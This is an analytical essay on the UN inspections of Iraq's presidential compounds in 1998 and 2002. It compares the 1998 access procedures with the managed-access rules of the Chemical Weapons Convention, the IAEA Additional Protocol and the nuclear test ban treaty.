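American and British forces bombed Iraq for 70 hours, starting on 16 December 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) of 19 December described attacks on leadership and command sites. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq* notes that the department listed presidential palaces among the targets.

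The best account of which palaces were targeted is by William Arkin, a defense analyst who obtained the target list. His Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) names five palaces among the 20 command-and-control targets. Four of them, Radwaniyah, Jabal Makhul, the Republican Palace and Sijood, share their names with compounds in the memorandum's annex. The attackers hit 18 of the 20 targets, so they must have hit at least two of those four palaces.

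Arkin writes that Saddam's sleeping quarters at Radwaniyah were one of the main targets on the first evening, and that bombs fell on separate buildings that housed units of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. He does not compare the bombed buildings with the perimeters that Duelfer and Rashid had agreed in April, so some could have stood outside them. Other counts of the palaces differ, and RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (1998) mentioned reports of seven. Still, the United States and Britain very likely bombed places that inspectors had surveyed eight months earlier.

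It is harder to show that the survey helped them. Arkin writes that the folders UNSCOM prepared for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the military's targeting folders. He relied on the target list and nearly a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. If he is right, inspection records helped the military choose targets, but he does not trace any bomb to a sketch or coordinate from the spring visits. The United States also had its own satellites and U-2 aircraft, and it had bombed Saddam's quarters at Radwaniyah in 1991, before UNSCOM existed.

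The strike on the Presidential Secretariat in central Baghdad shows how valuable a detailed plan of a building could be. On the first night, cruise missiles hit one wing at three points. Rear Admiral Thomas Wilson told reporters that the planners believed the wing contained an important command post and wanted to avoid a nearby girls' school. According to Arkin, the building held the office of Abid Hamoud, the presidential secretary who had accompanied the inspectors on most of their visits. Neither Wilson nor Arkin places the building inside one of the eight compounds.

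### When a claim of secrecy is a pretext

Many people suspected that Iraq cited security simply to hide weapons, and Aziz gave them good grounds. According to the report on his December 1997 talks with Butler, which the United Nations circulated, he acknowledged that Iraq had decided in 1991 to deny its biological weapons programme, which the Council had ordered it to disclose, and to destroy the traces. He justified this decision by "national security and survival".

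Iraq also changed its reasons to suit the occasion. In January 1998, according to Butler's report in that month's United Nations letter, Aziz asked UNSCOM to stop its U-2 flights because they threatened Iraq's security. Yet in April Iraq cited the U-2's pictures as a reason to do without helicopter photographs. Iraq should not have been trying to stop both sources of information while offering one as a substitute for the other.

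But the fear behind these arguments was real. The United States was threatening to bomb Iraq while Aziz was refusing to provide a map, and it later bombed presidential sites. It was also listening to Saddam's guards. Iraq's concern is hard to dismiss as only a pretext because events justified so much of it.

The two explanations are compatible because the Special Republican Guard both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. An inspector who learned how it moved documents would also learn how it moved the president, so a sincere effort to protect Saddam could also obstruct the search for weapons. The empty buildings fit both explanations too. Iraq told Duelfer that it had cleared them because it expected an air strike, which was plausible in February 1998, but clearing them would have removed any incriminating files as well as the furniture.

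Inspectors therefore gain little by trying to judge the host's motives. A more useful rule would require a host that objects to an inspection step to say what kind of fact it wants to protect and propose another way to answer the inspectors' question. The chief inspector would decide whether the alternative was adequate. Until then, nobody could move or destroy anything in the disputed area, and an inspector would stay there to make sure. If the host offered no adequate alternative within a fixed time, inspectors could go ahead or report a refusal, even if the secret was genuine.

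Under this rule, Iraq's objection to the helicopter landing at Basra was legitimate, because Iraq provided a car and the inspection continued. Aziz's position in December 1997 was obstruction, because he said no special arrangement could ever meet Iraq's concerns. His offer of a map in return for a written guarantee against bombing would also count as obstruction, because the inspectors had no power to give such a guarantee and the Council's president could hardly have promised how the United States would behave. The delayed file at Sijood is impossible to classify without knowing whether an inspector could see it while the team waited.

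The rule works less well for documents, because describing a secret too exactly gives some of it away. Iraq could name a category, such as the president's travel plans, and let one inspector read the file without taking notes. Fewer people would then learn the secret, but Iraq would still have to trust that inspector.

For that reason the inspectors need rules as well. The UN later tried to provide some of the missing protection through UNMOVIC, whose inspectors it employed and paid. Ritter writes that UNMOVIC would receive intelligence from governments but give none back. This answered Iraq's main complaint about confidentiality, but as a result British intelligence shared less about its human sources with UNMOVIC than it had with UNSCOM. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that opening secret information to all the UN's members "won't work".

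UNMOVIC also found a better way to handle papers. In January 2003 its inspectors discovered about 3,000 documents in the home of an Iraqi scientist, Faleh Hamza, and the Iraqi government objected when they tried to take them. Under the compromise Ritter describes, Hamza went with the documents to the UN's Baghdad headquarters, watched the inspectors copy them and was to receive a full copy. He would know exactly what the inspectors had learned, but he could not control who else would read it.

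## Advance notice, surprise and the right to return

Most of the papers at the presidential sites were gone when inspectors arrived in 1998, so the rules for copying them were of little use. Iraq received formal notice of the first visit a day ahead, but it had known for a month that inspectors were coming. After the inspectors left, Iraq denied that it had to let them back in.

### One day's notice and a month's warning

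Dhanapala gave the Foreign Ministry formal notice on 25 March, and inspectors entered Radwaniyah the next day, 31 days after Annan and Aziz signed the memorandum. In the report Annan sent to the Council in April, Duelfer stressed that this was not a no-notice inspection and that Iraq had been given over a month to prepare.

The Procedures did not require such a long delay, because they let Butler give notice at the gate. But he could not use them until Annan issued them on 9 March, 14 days after the signing, and assembling the experts and diplomats and sending them in took another 17 days. Nearly half of the warning time therefore arose because Annan and Aziz had agreed to open the compounds before anyone had written the rules for entering them.

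Butler at first hoped the inspections would be a surprise. "We don't want to telegraph in advance that we're coming," he said in an American television interview on 1 March, according to RFE/RL's *U.N.: Expert Teams Prepare For Full Iraq Inspections* (1998). Three weeks later, in Baghdad, he said the first inspections would probably take place within ten days, RFE/RL reported. By then Dhanapala had published a list of diplomats, so little was still secret.

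The purpose of the visits had also become more modest. In early March Butler spoke of searching the sites for hidden weapons, but the inspectors instead carried out a baseline survey, which did not depend on surprise.

The delay did the most harm at the Republican Palace, where presidential staff had their offices. Inspectors did not reach it until 1 April, 37 days after the signing and six days after they entered the first presidential site. Iraq had also known since the autumn of 1997 that UNSCOM wanted to see such places, so even an unannounced arrival in March could not have made up for those months of warning.

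### What the empty buildings proved

Duelfer reported that all the compounds had "undergone extensive evacuation", and the few documents and computers left were all in Baghdad. Iraq said this was because it had expected a military strike.

UNMOVIC recalled that Iraq had moved equipment out of other facilities in anticipation of air strikes, and that monitoring cameras there had been useful when it did. The danger of air strikes remained when the inspectors arrived, since Clinton had promised to keep the enlarged American force in the Gulf until he was sure that Iraq would comply.

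But in its explanation, Iraq did not say where the contents had gone. It could have supported its account by listing what it had moved and showing inspectors the new location. UNSCOM had asked for similar information after the November 1997 crisis, when Iraq moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring. According to UNSCOM, Iraq replied that the information was not necessary. UNSCOM then carried out several inspections and found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for banned purposes. Moving items was therefore not proof of guilt, but Iraq's failure to account for them made an innocent explanation hard to check.

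Inspectors could not tell from the empty rooms whether the compounds had ever held incriminating papers. If Iraq would have cleared the compounds anyway for fear of bombing, the rooms would have been empty whether or not there had been anything to hide. Duelfer's team also had not come to search, and it made only spot checks of papers and computers.

The inspectors reported no factory, which was useful evidence about large installations but had little bearing on documents. A month is long enough to remove files, but hardly enough to dismantle a chemical plant without leaving a trace. The experts established the general purpose of most buildings, and at Jabal Makhul they examined the underground rainwater system in detail. According to an UNSCOM official whom Leklem cites, the visits helped inspectors judge whether the facilities could store or produce banned weapons.

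Negative samples are weaker evidence of Iraq's innocence than Aziz suggested. When he cited the inspectors' samples as proof, he added that Iraq had asked the inspectors to test "even leaves and grass", Disarmament Diplomacy reports. UNMOVIC warned that a negative result can easily mislead, particularly when the host has thoroughly cleaned the site. It recorded that inspectors did not find traces of VX on Iraqi equipment until 1997, after they had identified the plant that made the VX. Some disinfectant-contaminated biological samples from the early inspections tested positive for Iraq's strain of anthrax only after laboratory methods had improved.

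### The quarrel over going back

UNSCOM intended the survey as the first step in a longer plan. According to its April 1998 report, the data would help focus later and "potentially no-notice" inspections. A small team that already knew which building held the offices could go straight there, before anyone had time to clear it. Duelfer thought the evacuation made return visits more important. Without them, UNSCOM would have little more than a description of empty buildings in spring 1998.

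On 18 February, before Annan left for Baghdad, IPS reported that Iraq had proposed time limits on monitoring the presidential sites and that Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, had rejected them. The memorandum set no time limits and provided for "initial and subsequent entries".

The dispute returned during the visits, when Duelfer asked for notice of changes to the compounds. Rashid told him that Iraq had agreed only to a process of finite duration, and that Duelfer knew this well. Duelfer answered that long-term monitoring would require continued access and that he believed Annan agreed. They left the question out of their signed note, and Duelfer warned the Council that it had "only been postponed".

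On 16 April a reporter asked Annan about this warning. Annan said the agreement was not for one time only and allowed UNSCOM "to go again and to go back again". Aita (1998) records in *Annan* that he also said this issue had taken up more of the negotiations than others, until he reached an agreement with Saddam himself. Annan hoped that any change of policy would come from Saddam or Aziz, and he advised against jumping to conclusions whenever an Iraqi official made a statement. He had received no official word that Iraq was ending its cooperation.

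UNSCOM's report of the same day was blunter, stating that the timing of visits might vary but that the right of access "will be exercised". By 22 April Richardson was telling reporters that Iraq had said it would not allow repeat inspections.

Annan had the better case. He had negotiated the point in person, and Iraq's earlier proposal suggests that it had sought a time limit and failed to get one. But he relied partly on a conversation with Saddam, which Rashid could ignore more easily than a written sentence. A clause allowing visits for as long as monitoring continued would have left much less to argue about.

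The dispute had large consequences for long-term monitoring, which could not work if eight sites were permanently closed to inspectors. Iraq could move banned papers or equipment into a compound as soon as the inspectors had left, and it would know from UNSCOM's careful work on the boundaries exactly which areas were safe.

Iraq also had less and less reason to agree to a second round. On 27 April the Council reviewed the sanctions and left them unchanged. The next day Mohammed Said al-Sahaf, Iraq's foreign minister, and Rashid told reporters in New York that Iraq was very disappointed because it believed it had complied with the Council's resolutions, according to a United Nations (1998) summary. Iraq had opened its palaces in the hope of faster progress on sanctions, and it had no clearer prospect of progress if it allowed further visits.

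### How the inspections ended

Relations remained fairly good for a few weeks. On 6 May Butler told the Council that Iraq had met its demands on access well enough for the Council to end the travel ban it had imposed on Iraqi officials the previous November. By August the two sides were arguing about whether Iraq had disarmed.

Butler visited Baghdad from 2 to 4 August. Aziz wanted him to tell the Council that Iraq had no banned weapons left, and Butler refused because UNSCOM could not verify it. In the letter accompanying his account of the talks, Butler (1998) wrote that UNSCOM could still finish its disarmament work quickly if Iraq disclosed everything and cooperated honestly. On 5 August Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections but allowed monitoring of known sites to continue. In September the Council called the decision "totally unacceptable", as UNSCOM noted in its October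 report.

On 31 October Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM's monitoring as well. It reversed both decisions in mid-November, when American and British air strikes were imminent, and the inspectors came back. Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq had not cooperated fully. His staff left the country the next day, just before the bombing began, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return.

UNSCOM appears never to have used the Procedures again after the first round in March and April. It had about four months to do so before Iraq's August decision, and about four weeks in November and December. A second visit would have required diplomats and another report from Dhanapala to the Council, and there is no sign of either. As a result, nobody tested Annan's interpretation of the agreement, and the inspectors never made the surprise visits they had prepared the survey for.

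Iraq shut down the whole inspection system before the question of returning to the palaces came up in practice, so a blocked return did not cause the collapse. Better wording in the memorandum might have settled the dispute with Rashid, but it would not have kept inspectors in the country once Iraq had decided that cooperation would not end the sanctions.

### Resolutions 1284 and 1441

On 17 December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284. The Washington Institute noted that the resolution also lifted the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports and gave the Council closer control over the new body. The Council again demanded immediate and unrestricted access, but Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years.

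Resolution 1284 did not clearly end the special rules for the presidential sites. In the autumn of 2002, after Iraq had offered to readmit inspectors, Hans Blix, by then head of UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, met Iraqi officials in Vienna. Iraq agreed to immediate and unrestricted access to the places it had once called sensitive, which ended Ekéus's 1996 rules. But in a letter of 8 October to General Amir al-Saadi, an adviser in Iraq's presidential office, Blix and ElBaradei noted that special procedures had applied to the eight compounds since 1998. They wrote that they would inspect the compounds with the same professionalism "should these sites be subject" to the ordinary rules, but did not claim that the special procedures had lapsed.

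Acting under Chapter VII, the UN Security Council settled the matter on 8 November 2002 with *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which gave inspectors access to presidential sites "equal to that at other sites", notwithstanding Resolution 1154. The text does not name the memorandum, but it overrides the resolution that had endorsed it and sets aside "prior understandings" in general. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) accordingly describes the memorandum as superseded. All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, and Iraq accepted it on 13 November.

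Several of its provisions dealt directly with the disputes of 1998.

| Dispute in 1998 | What Resolution 1441 provided |
|---|---|
| Iraq wanted a diplomat in every building | The same access as at other sites, where inspectors needed no diplomats |
| Iraq objected to the makeup of Ritter's team | UNMOVIC and the IAEA chose their own teams |
| People could move things while inspectors waited | Inspectors could freeze all ground and air movement in and around a site |
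| Iraq refused helicopter landings inside the compounds | Inspectors could fly and land aircraft without restriction |
| Iraq resisted the examination of state documents | Inspectors could see any record, and could seize documents and take them abroad |
| Iraq said the visits were finite | Inspectors could visit any site, with no limit on repeat visits |

The resolution also made the October letter binding on Iraq. Under the letter, UNMOVIC and the IAEA decided how many inspectors a site needed, and Iraq could not destroy relevant items or records unless inspectors asked it to and were present.

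### Sijood, 3 December 2002

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and the first visit to a presidential site followed six days later, at Sijood in Baghdad. The most detailed timetable comes from a daily Iraqi report that the country's ambassador to the UN passed to the Council (Aldouri (2002), in *Identical letters dated 3 December 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*).

Eighteen UNMOVIC inspectors, led by Demetrius Perricos, left their Baghdad headquarters at 8.25 in the morning. Five from the IAEA followed at 8.30 under Jacques Baute, who had been the agency's senior representative on the 1998 mission. Both teams reached the palace at 8.55, and some inspectors went to the rear gate at the same time. Perricos asked to enter at 9.00, and Iraq agreed two minutes later. The 23 inspectors split into six groups and visited every building, while some IAEA experts checked the rooms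 for radiation. The teams left at 10.30.

The UN's account matches Iraq's, although Iraq had an interest in appearing prompt. UN News' *UN weapons inspectors visit presidential site in Iraq* describes the visit as unannounced and reports that the team entered within a few minutes. The inspectors froze the site so that nobody could leave, but they let senior Iraqi officials enter, a small courtesy that did not help anyone remove evidence.

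In 1998 the inspectors arrived with 20 diplomats and a convoy of vehicles, after Iraq had emptied the buildings. At the later inspection of Sijood, inspectors waited seven minutes to be let in. That is long enough to burn a few pages or wipe a disk, but much too short to clear a palace, especially with inspectors at both gates.

Iraq allowed the visit but complained about it. In its report, it called Sijood a palace of hospitality, where the presidency had given a banquet for members of the public two days earlier. It also asked which weapons the inspectors could have been looking for, since they wore no masks or protective clothing. According to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002), Perricos told reporters that the team had been looking for documents and other records, and that Resolution 1441 opened every site in the country.

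The visit was still only partly a surprise. Iraq did not know the day, but it had known since 8 November that inspectors could enter any palace, so it had 25 days to remove anything it wanted to hide. The building had also just held a public banquet, which made it an unlikely place to keep secret documents. Neither the Iraqi nor the UN account mentions any discovery. The Sijood visit shows that inspectors could enter a presidential site quickly and without diplomats, but it is poor evidence that a sudden visit would have found hidden papers.

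### Why Iraq opened the gates in 2002

The quick entry cannot be credited to Resolution 1441's strict terms alone. The Council had already demanded unrestricted access to every building in 1991, in Resolution 707, yet Iraq refused it at the palaces for months in 1997 and 1998.

The threat of war was greater in 2002. American and other forces were gathering in the Gulf, as they had in February 1998. Washington had threatened only air strikes then, but many people now expected an invasion. The Council had called the resolution Iraq's "final opportunity" to comply. In 1998 Iraq could look to France and Russia for a compromise on the compounds, but both voted in November 2002 to abolish the special rules. They still disagreed with Washington about when force would be lawful.

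UNMOVIC was also more independent of governments than UNSCOM had been. Its inspectors trained for several weeks before deploying, while UNSCOM's had mostly trained on the job. UNMOVIC could also buy high-resolution satellite images commercially and depended less on photographs from governments. Baute could draw on the experience of 1998.

Iraq was letting inspectors into sites across the country, not only the palaces. The Sanctions and Security Research Project's *The Progress of UN Disarmament in Iraq* (2003) quotes Blix telling the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well so far". ElBaradei likewise reported access without conditions or delay. By the time inspections ended on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including palaces, private homes and Republican Guard facilities. Iraq opened ordinary sites as readily as the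 palaces, which suggests that it had decided to let inspectors in generally, probably in the hope of avoiding an invasion.

The pressure is probably the main reason Iraq opened the gates. The new rules better explain what happened next, because they let 23 inspectors stop people from leaving and split up without waiting for diplomats. If Iraq could have insisted on a diplomat in every building, as in 1998, six groups would have needed six diplomats.

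### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group found no significant stocks of banned weapons after the invasion. Duelfer (2010), who headed the group in 2004, confirmed this in the Foreign Service Journal. His conclusion carries weight because he had spent years at UNSCOM doubting Iraq's claims. The group also found that Iraq's capability to make such weapons was "essentially destroyed in 1991" (Washington Times, 2004).

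These findings concern the whole country, so they apply to the eight compounds only by inference. They make it unlikely that Iraq was hiding stocks of weapons in the palaces in 1997 or that it carried any out before the inspectors came. They do not rule out hidden documents. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons programmes once sanctions had ended and tried to preserve the necessary knowledge, so his government would have had papers to hide even if it had no weapons.

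Iraq did withhold some facts. UNMOVIC records that in 2004 Iraqi scientists told the Survey Group about a site where they had destroyed biological agent, and that Iraq had never declared this site, even in its supposedly complete account of December 2002. Searching a palace would not necessarily have revealed it.

Iraq's reasons for closing the compounds remain uncertain. Later scholarship has emphasized Saddam's fear for his safety, and American bombing and eavesdropping showed that this fear was well founded. The fear also explains why Iraq so strongly resisted maps and positioning devices in places where it probably had no weapons.

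Saddam may also have wanted other countries to keep suspecting that he had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that the war with Iran had convinced him that chemical weapons and missiles were essential to Iraq's security, and closing the palaces would have helped keep Iran uncertain. But in early 1998 Iraq was insisting more categorically than ever that it had no banned weapons left, which is inconsistent with such a bluff. Iran may have been a reason to leave some doubts unresolved, but concern for Saddam's safety better explains why Iraq closed these particular sites.

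### What UNMOVIC concluded about surprise

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* supports no-notice inspection with full access, both for finding banned weapons and for long-term monitoring. But it says that inspections alone, "no matter how fast and targeted", would probably not stop a host from hiding or destroying documents. This admission deserves attention because UNMOVIC's inspectors had an interest in showing that their methods worked.

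Inspectors responded by looking for evidence that Iraq could not reach. Iraq had bought equipment and materials from more than 200 foreign suppliers, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. Iraq could destroy its own copy of a contract but not the supplier's. Inspectors combined purchase records, interviews, defectors' accounts and chemical samples to expose what Iraq had denied about VX. A surprise visit to a palace could have added to such evidence, but inspectors did not have to depend on one.

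Surprise also depended on inspectors keeping their targets secret. This was harder because UNSCOM's teams shared vehicles, medics and interpreters and had to coordinate their plans. Sometimes two teams arrived at the same place by accident. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* says that Iraqi agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, and that agents as far away as Bahrain and New York tried to learn their targets. The foundation is an American think tank critical of Iraq, but the claim is plausible because UNMOVIC swept its own Baghdad offices for listening devices. A host may therefore get more warning than the notice period in an agreement provides.

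UNMOVIC considered political support more important than any inspection technique. It argued that inspectors need the Council's permanent members to be united and to back them with military, economic and political pressure, because a host country will exploit any division among those members. Even with that support, inspectors depend on the host's cooperation. UNMOVIC also doubted that future inspectors would be allowed to go anywhere at any time, because the Council had imposed those terms on a country that had just lost a war.

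UNMOVIC's evidence is stronger on the right to return than on surprise. The commission found that a lasting inspection presence had itself deterred Iraq. In 1992 and 1993 Iraq tried to conceal some banned missile projects but stopped them once the monitoring system was fully working. It resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

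## Managed access in arms control treaties compared with the 1998 rules

Most governments accept inspectors by treaty rather than after losing a war, and they will not sign a treaty that exposes all their secrets. Three agreements completed before Annan issued the Procedures in March 1998 deal with this problem: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 and the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

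None of the three agreements defines managed access in a single sentence, but all three generally require a host that withholds something to help the inspectors answer their question in another way. The test ban treaty also defines "access" as both entering a place and carrying out inspection work there. A host can therefore manage access by covering a screen in an open room as well as by keeping a door shut.

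### A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that members of the convention have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, a challenge inspection can take place at any facility, declared or not. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

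Under Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the requesting state names the site and draws the perimeter it wants. This perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and cannot cut through an existing security fence. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach their point of entry into the country.

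If the host rejects the requested perimeter, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose another. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested area, so the host can enlarge the area but cannot remove a building from it. The two sides may negotiate at the point of entry during those 24 hours. The host must bring the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of arrival, and negotiations can continue there for another 72 hours. If the two sides still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final.

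A host that wins this argument keeps the inspectors' cameras and sampling equipment farther from its buildings at first. But within 108 hours of the team's arrival, it must still give some access inside the perimeter that the other state requested. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the host has up to five days between learning of the inspection and giving access. Access comes sooner at declared sites, where the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours. At a declared chemical plant, the briefing can then take no more than three hours.

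The delay gives a host time to move things, so within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may examine departing vehicles, although the host can shield a load if it shows in another way that the load is innocent. They may not search departing people or their private cars, so these rules could stop a truck full of chemical drums but not somebody carrying files out in a briefcase.

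Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a scale map and points out what it considers sensitive. The two sides then negotiate how much the inspectors will see in each place. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitution's limits on searches, and it may protect its national security. Among other measures, it can:

- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
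- log off computer systems and turn off data displays
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

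Random selection is useful because the inspectors choose the rooms. Suppose a building has 100 similar rooms and the host lets the inspectors see 20. If the host has hidden something in one room, the inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it. If banned work occupies five rooms, the chance of missing all five is (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96), or about 32 percent. The inspectors then have a 68 percent chance of seeing at least one. The method is much better at detecting a production line than a single cabinet of papers. It also fails if the host can move things after the inspectors announce their choice.

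The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. No citizen of the requesting or the inspected state may serve on the team. The requesting state can send an observer, who may advise the team and contact the nearest embassy but sees only what the host allows. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host can ask the OPCW to leave confidential details out of the final report, but the OPCW decides.

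### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

In ordinary inspections, the IAEA checks nuclear material that states have declared. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) of the Congressional Research Service recount that after the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large secret weapons programme that annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed. Partly in response, the IAEA's members approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can adopt alongside its safeguards agreement. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints both the model safeguards agreement and the model protocol.

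Under the protocol, a state declares much more about its nuclear industry, including the use of every building on a nuclear site. The IAEA can then make selective visits, which it calls complementary access. It gives at least 24 hours' written notice and states its reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA normally has to let the state explain an inconsistency before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

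Article 7 lets a state request managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". The IAEA and the state must then agree on arrangements. For instance, a company that enriches uranium might cover the inside of a machine while inspectors take swabs from the floor around it.

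The article lists no protective measures and sets no timetable, but it requires that the arrangements not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The state may, but need not, tell the IAEA in advance where it is likely to want managed access. Such a list would make it easier to recognize a claim of secrecy invented when inspectors arrive.

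Article 5 sets out the duty to offer an alternative, which applies only at some locations. A state must let inspectors into any place on a declared nuclear site. If it is "unable" to open certain other locations, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, and the state can offer adjacent ground if it cannot open the place itself. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples leave the question unresolved.

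Article 7 does not specify whose position prevails if the two sides cannot agree on arrangements. They would have to use the safeguards agreement, which provides for consultation and arbitration and allows the IAEA's Board of Governors to demand action in urgent cases.

### Restricted-access sites in the test ban treaty

Inspectors under the test ban treaty would look for signs of a nuclear explosion, usually underground. According to the American government's analysis in FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, they could search a continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres with a team of up to 40, or more during drilling. An area that large may well contain military bases and factories unrelated to the explosion, so the treaty has detailed rules for closing parts of it. The CTBTO (2023), which is preparing to carry out the inspections, provides the treaty's text.

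A member state requests an inspection based on seismic or other technical evidence, and at least 30 members of the Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours. The team must arrive within six days of the request and start work within another 72 hours. The host receives formal notice at least 24 hours before the team arrives, but it learns of the request within six hours, so it may have nearly nine days to prepare.

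The host can then declare restricted-access sites. Each may cover up to 4 square kilometres, and all of them together up to 50. Each must have clear boundaries that inspectors can reach, and adjacent sites must be at least 20 metres apart. The host does not have to reveal a site's location until the team asks to enter a place that contains all or part of it.

Inspectors may place their equipment up to the boundary and look at any open ground inside. They must first try to do their work from outside. If they credibly show the host that this is impossible, some of them may enter for specific tasks, but the host may first cover unrelated equipment.

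The eight presidential compounds, which Annan's surveyors measured at about 31.5 square kilometres in total, would have fitted within the limit on total area. But Radwaniyah, at 17.8 square kilometres, was far above the limit for a single site. Iraq would have had to divide it into at least five sites, with strips of ground between them where inspectors could work. Under these limits, a host therefore has to decide which parts of a large compound most need protection.

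The treaty protects buildings even more strongly. With a few exceptions, such as the entrance to a mine, inspectors cannot enter a building until the Council has considered their progress report, which they have up to 25 days to submit. This rule makes some sense in a search for an underground explosion, but would have been useless for finding documents.

The host also makes the final decision on any access. The FAS analysis shows that the United States expected to refuse access in exceptional cases. A refusal has consequences, however, because the inspectors' report must describe the access they received and any alternatives the host offered. The treaty also forbids a host to use its right of protection to conceal a violation.

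### The treaties and the Procedures side by side

| | 1998 Procedures | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on entry | The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA | A member state requests it; the team and the host negotiate how much access to give | The IAEA | At least 30 Council members approve the inspection; the host has the final say on access |
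| Notice | At a time the inspectors chose | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | At least 24 hours; two hours or less in some cases | At least 24 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Team size | No limit | The smallest team that can do the job | No figure | Up to 40, or more during drilling |
| Outside observers | At least two diplomats | One from the requesting state | None | Up to three, if the host agrees |
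| What the host may hide | Not defined | Papers, equipment and areas unrelated to chemical weapons | Commercial and proliferation-sensitive information | Unrelated equipment and up to 50 square kilometres of land |
| Duty to offer alternatives | None | Yes | Yes, at some locations | Yes |
| Handling of data | No specific rule | Inspectors keep only relevant material; the host comments on the draft report | The IAEA must protect secrets it learns | The host receives copies and may keep sensitive photographs |
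| Disputes | The team decides after hearing Iraq's comments | Negotiation; the host's perimeter stands after 72 hours | Consultation and the safeguards agreement's rules | Negotiation; the host decides |

The Procedures favored inspectors more than any of the treaties did on entry, notice and disputes, and they gave less protection to the host's secrets.

The treaties already addressed some of the disputes of spring 1998. Iraq objected to satellite positioning devices, but the chemical weapons and test ban treaties both allow inspectors to use location-finding equipment. Photography from helicopters was a harder question. The test ban treaty lets inspectors take pictures from the air but allows the host to restrict the flight's height and duration, supply its own camera operator and keep the originals under joint seal. These terms could have met much of Iraq's concern while still giving UNSCOM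 its pictures. Iraq's refusal to let helicopters land would also have been fairly normal under the test ban treaty, which generally permits landings during these flights only for refuelling or staging.

Iraq's complaint about the makeup of Ritter's team also looks less unusual when compared with ordinary practice. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes each inspector to the state, which has 30 days to accept or reject them. The test ban treaty gives states a similar right but does not let them remove anyone from a team after they have received notice of an inspection. Iraq objected after Ritter's team had begun work, and the test ban treaty's rule is meant to prevent such late objections.

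The treaties use observers for a different purpose. Their observers come from or represent the state that made the accusation, and the host decides how much they see. To protect itself, the host can send its own officials with the inspectors, as long as they do not cause delay. None of the three agreements includes anything like Iraq's demand for a foreign diplomat in every building.

One of the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules would have helped Iraq hide evidence. The first protective measure the convention lists is removing sensitive papers from offices, which is close to what Iraq did at the palaces. The convention allows this only for papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and the host would still have to address the inspectors' suspicion by other means. But inspectors who find an empty cabinet cannot tell which papers were in it. UNSCOM was looking mainly for documents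 and could hardly have worked under such a rule.

### Whether the 1998 rules were managed access

The 1998 rules were a form of managed access in a loose sense, because they put special conditions on entry but left the inspectors free to do their task. They did not list protective measures such as covering equipment or closing off rooms, but this does not count against them, because Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, which provides for managed access, has no such list either.

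Article 7 identifies the kinds of information that a state may protect. The Procedures that Annan issued do not, and the memorandum contains only a general promise to respect Iraq's concerns. The treaties also tie a state's right to withhold information or access to a duty to offer other proof. Under the Procedures, an Iraqi official could only ask inspectors to leave a file alone or stay out of a room, but if they agreed, Iraq did not have to offer other proof.

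Annan could not give Iraq a right to withhold anything, because that would have overridden the Council. But without reducing the inspectors' access, he could have written rules for storing and copying what they recorded, or required Iraq to suggest a substitute whenever it objected to a step. The 1998 rules provided for witnesses and courteous conduct, and calling them managed access in the treaties' sense is misleading.

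The inspectors and the Iraqis came closer to managed access in improvised compromises. At Basra, for example, Iraq supplied a car in place of a helicopter landing. Neither side wanted to turn these compromises into rules.

### How much use the treaty rules have had

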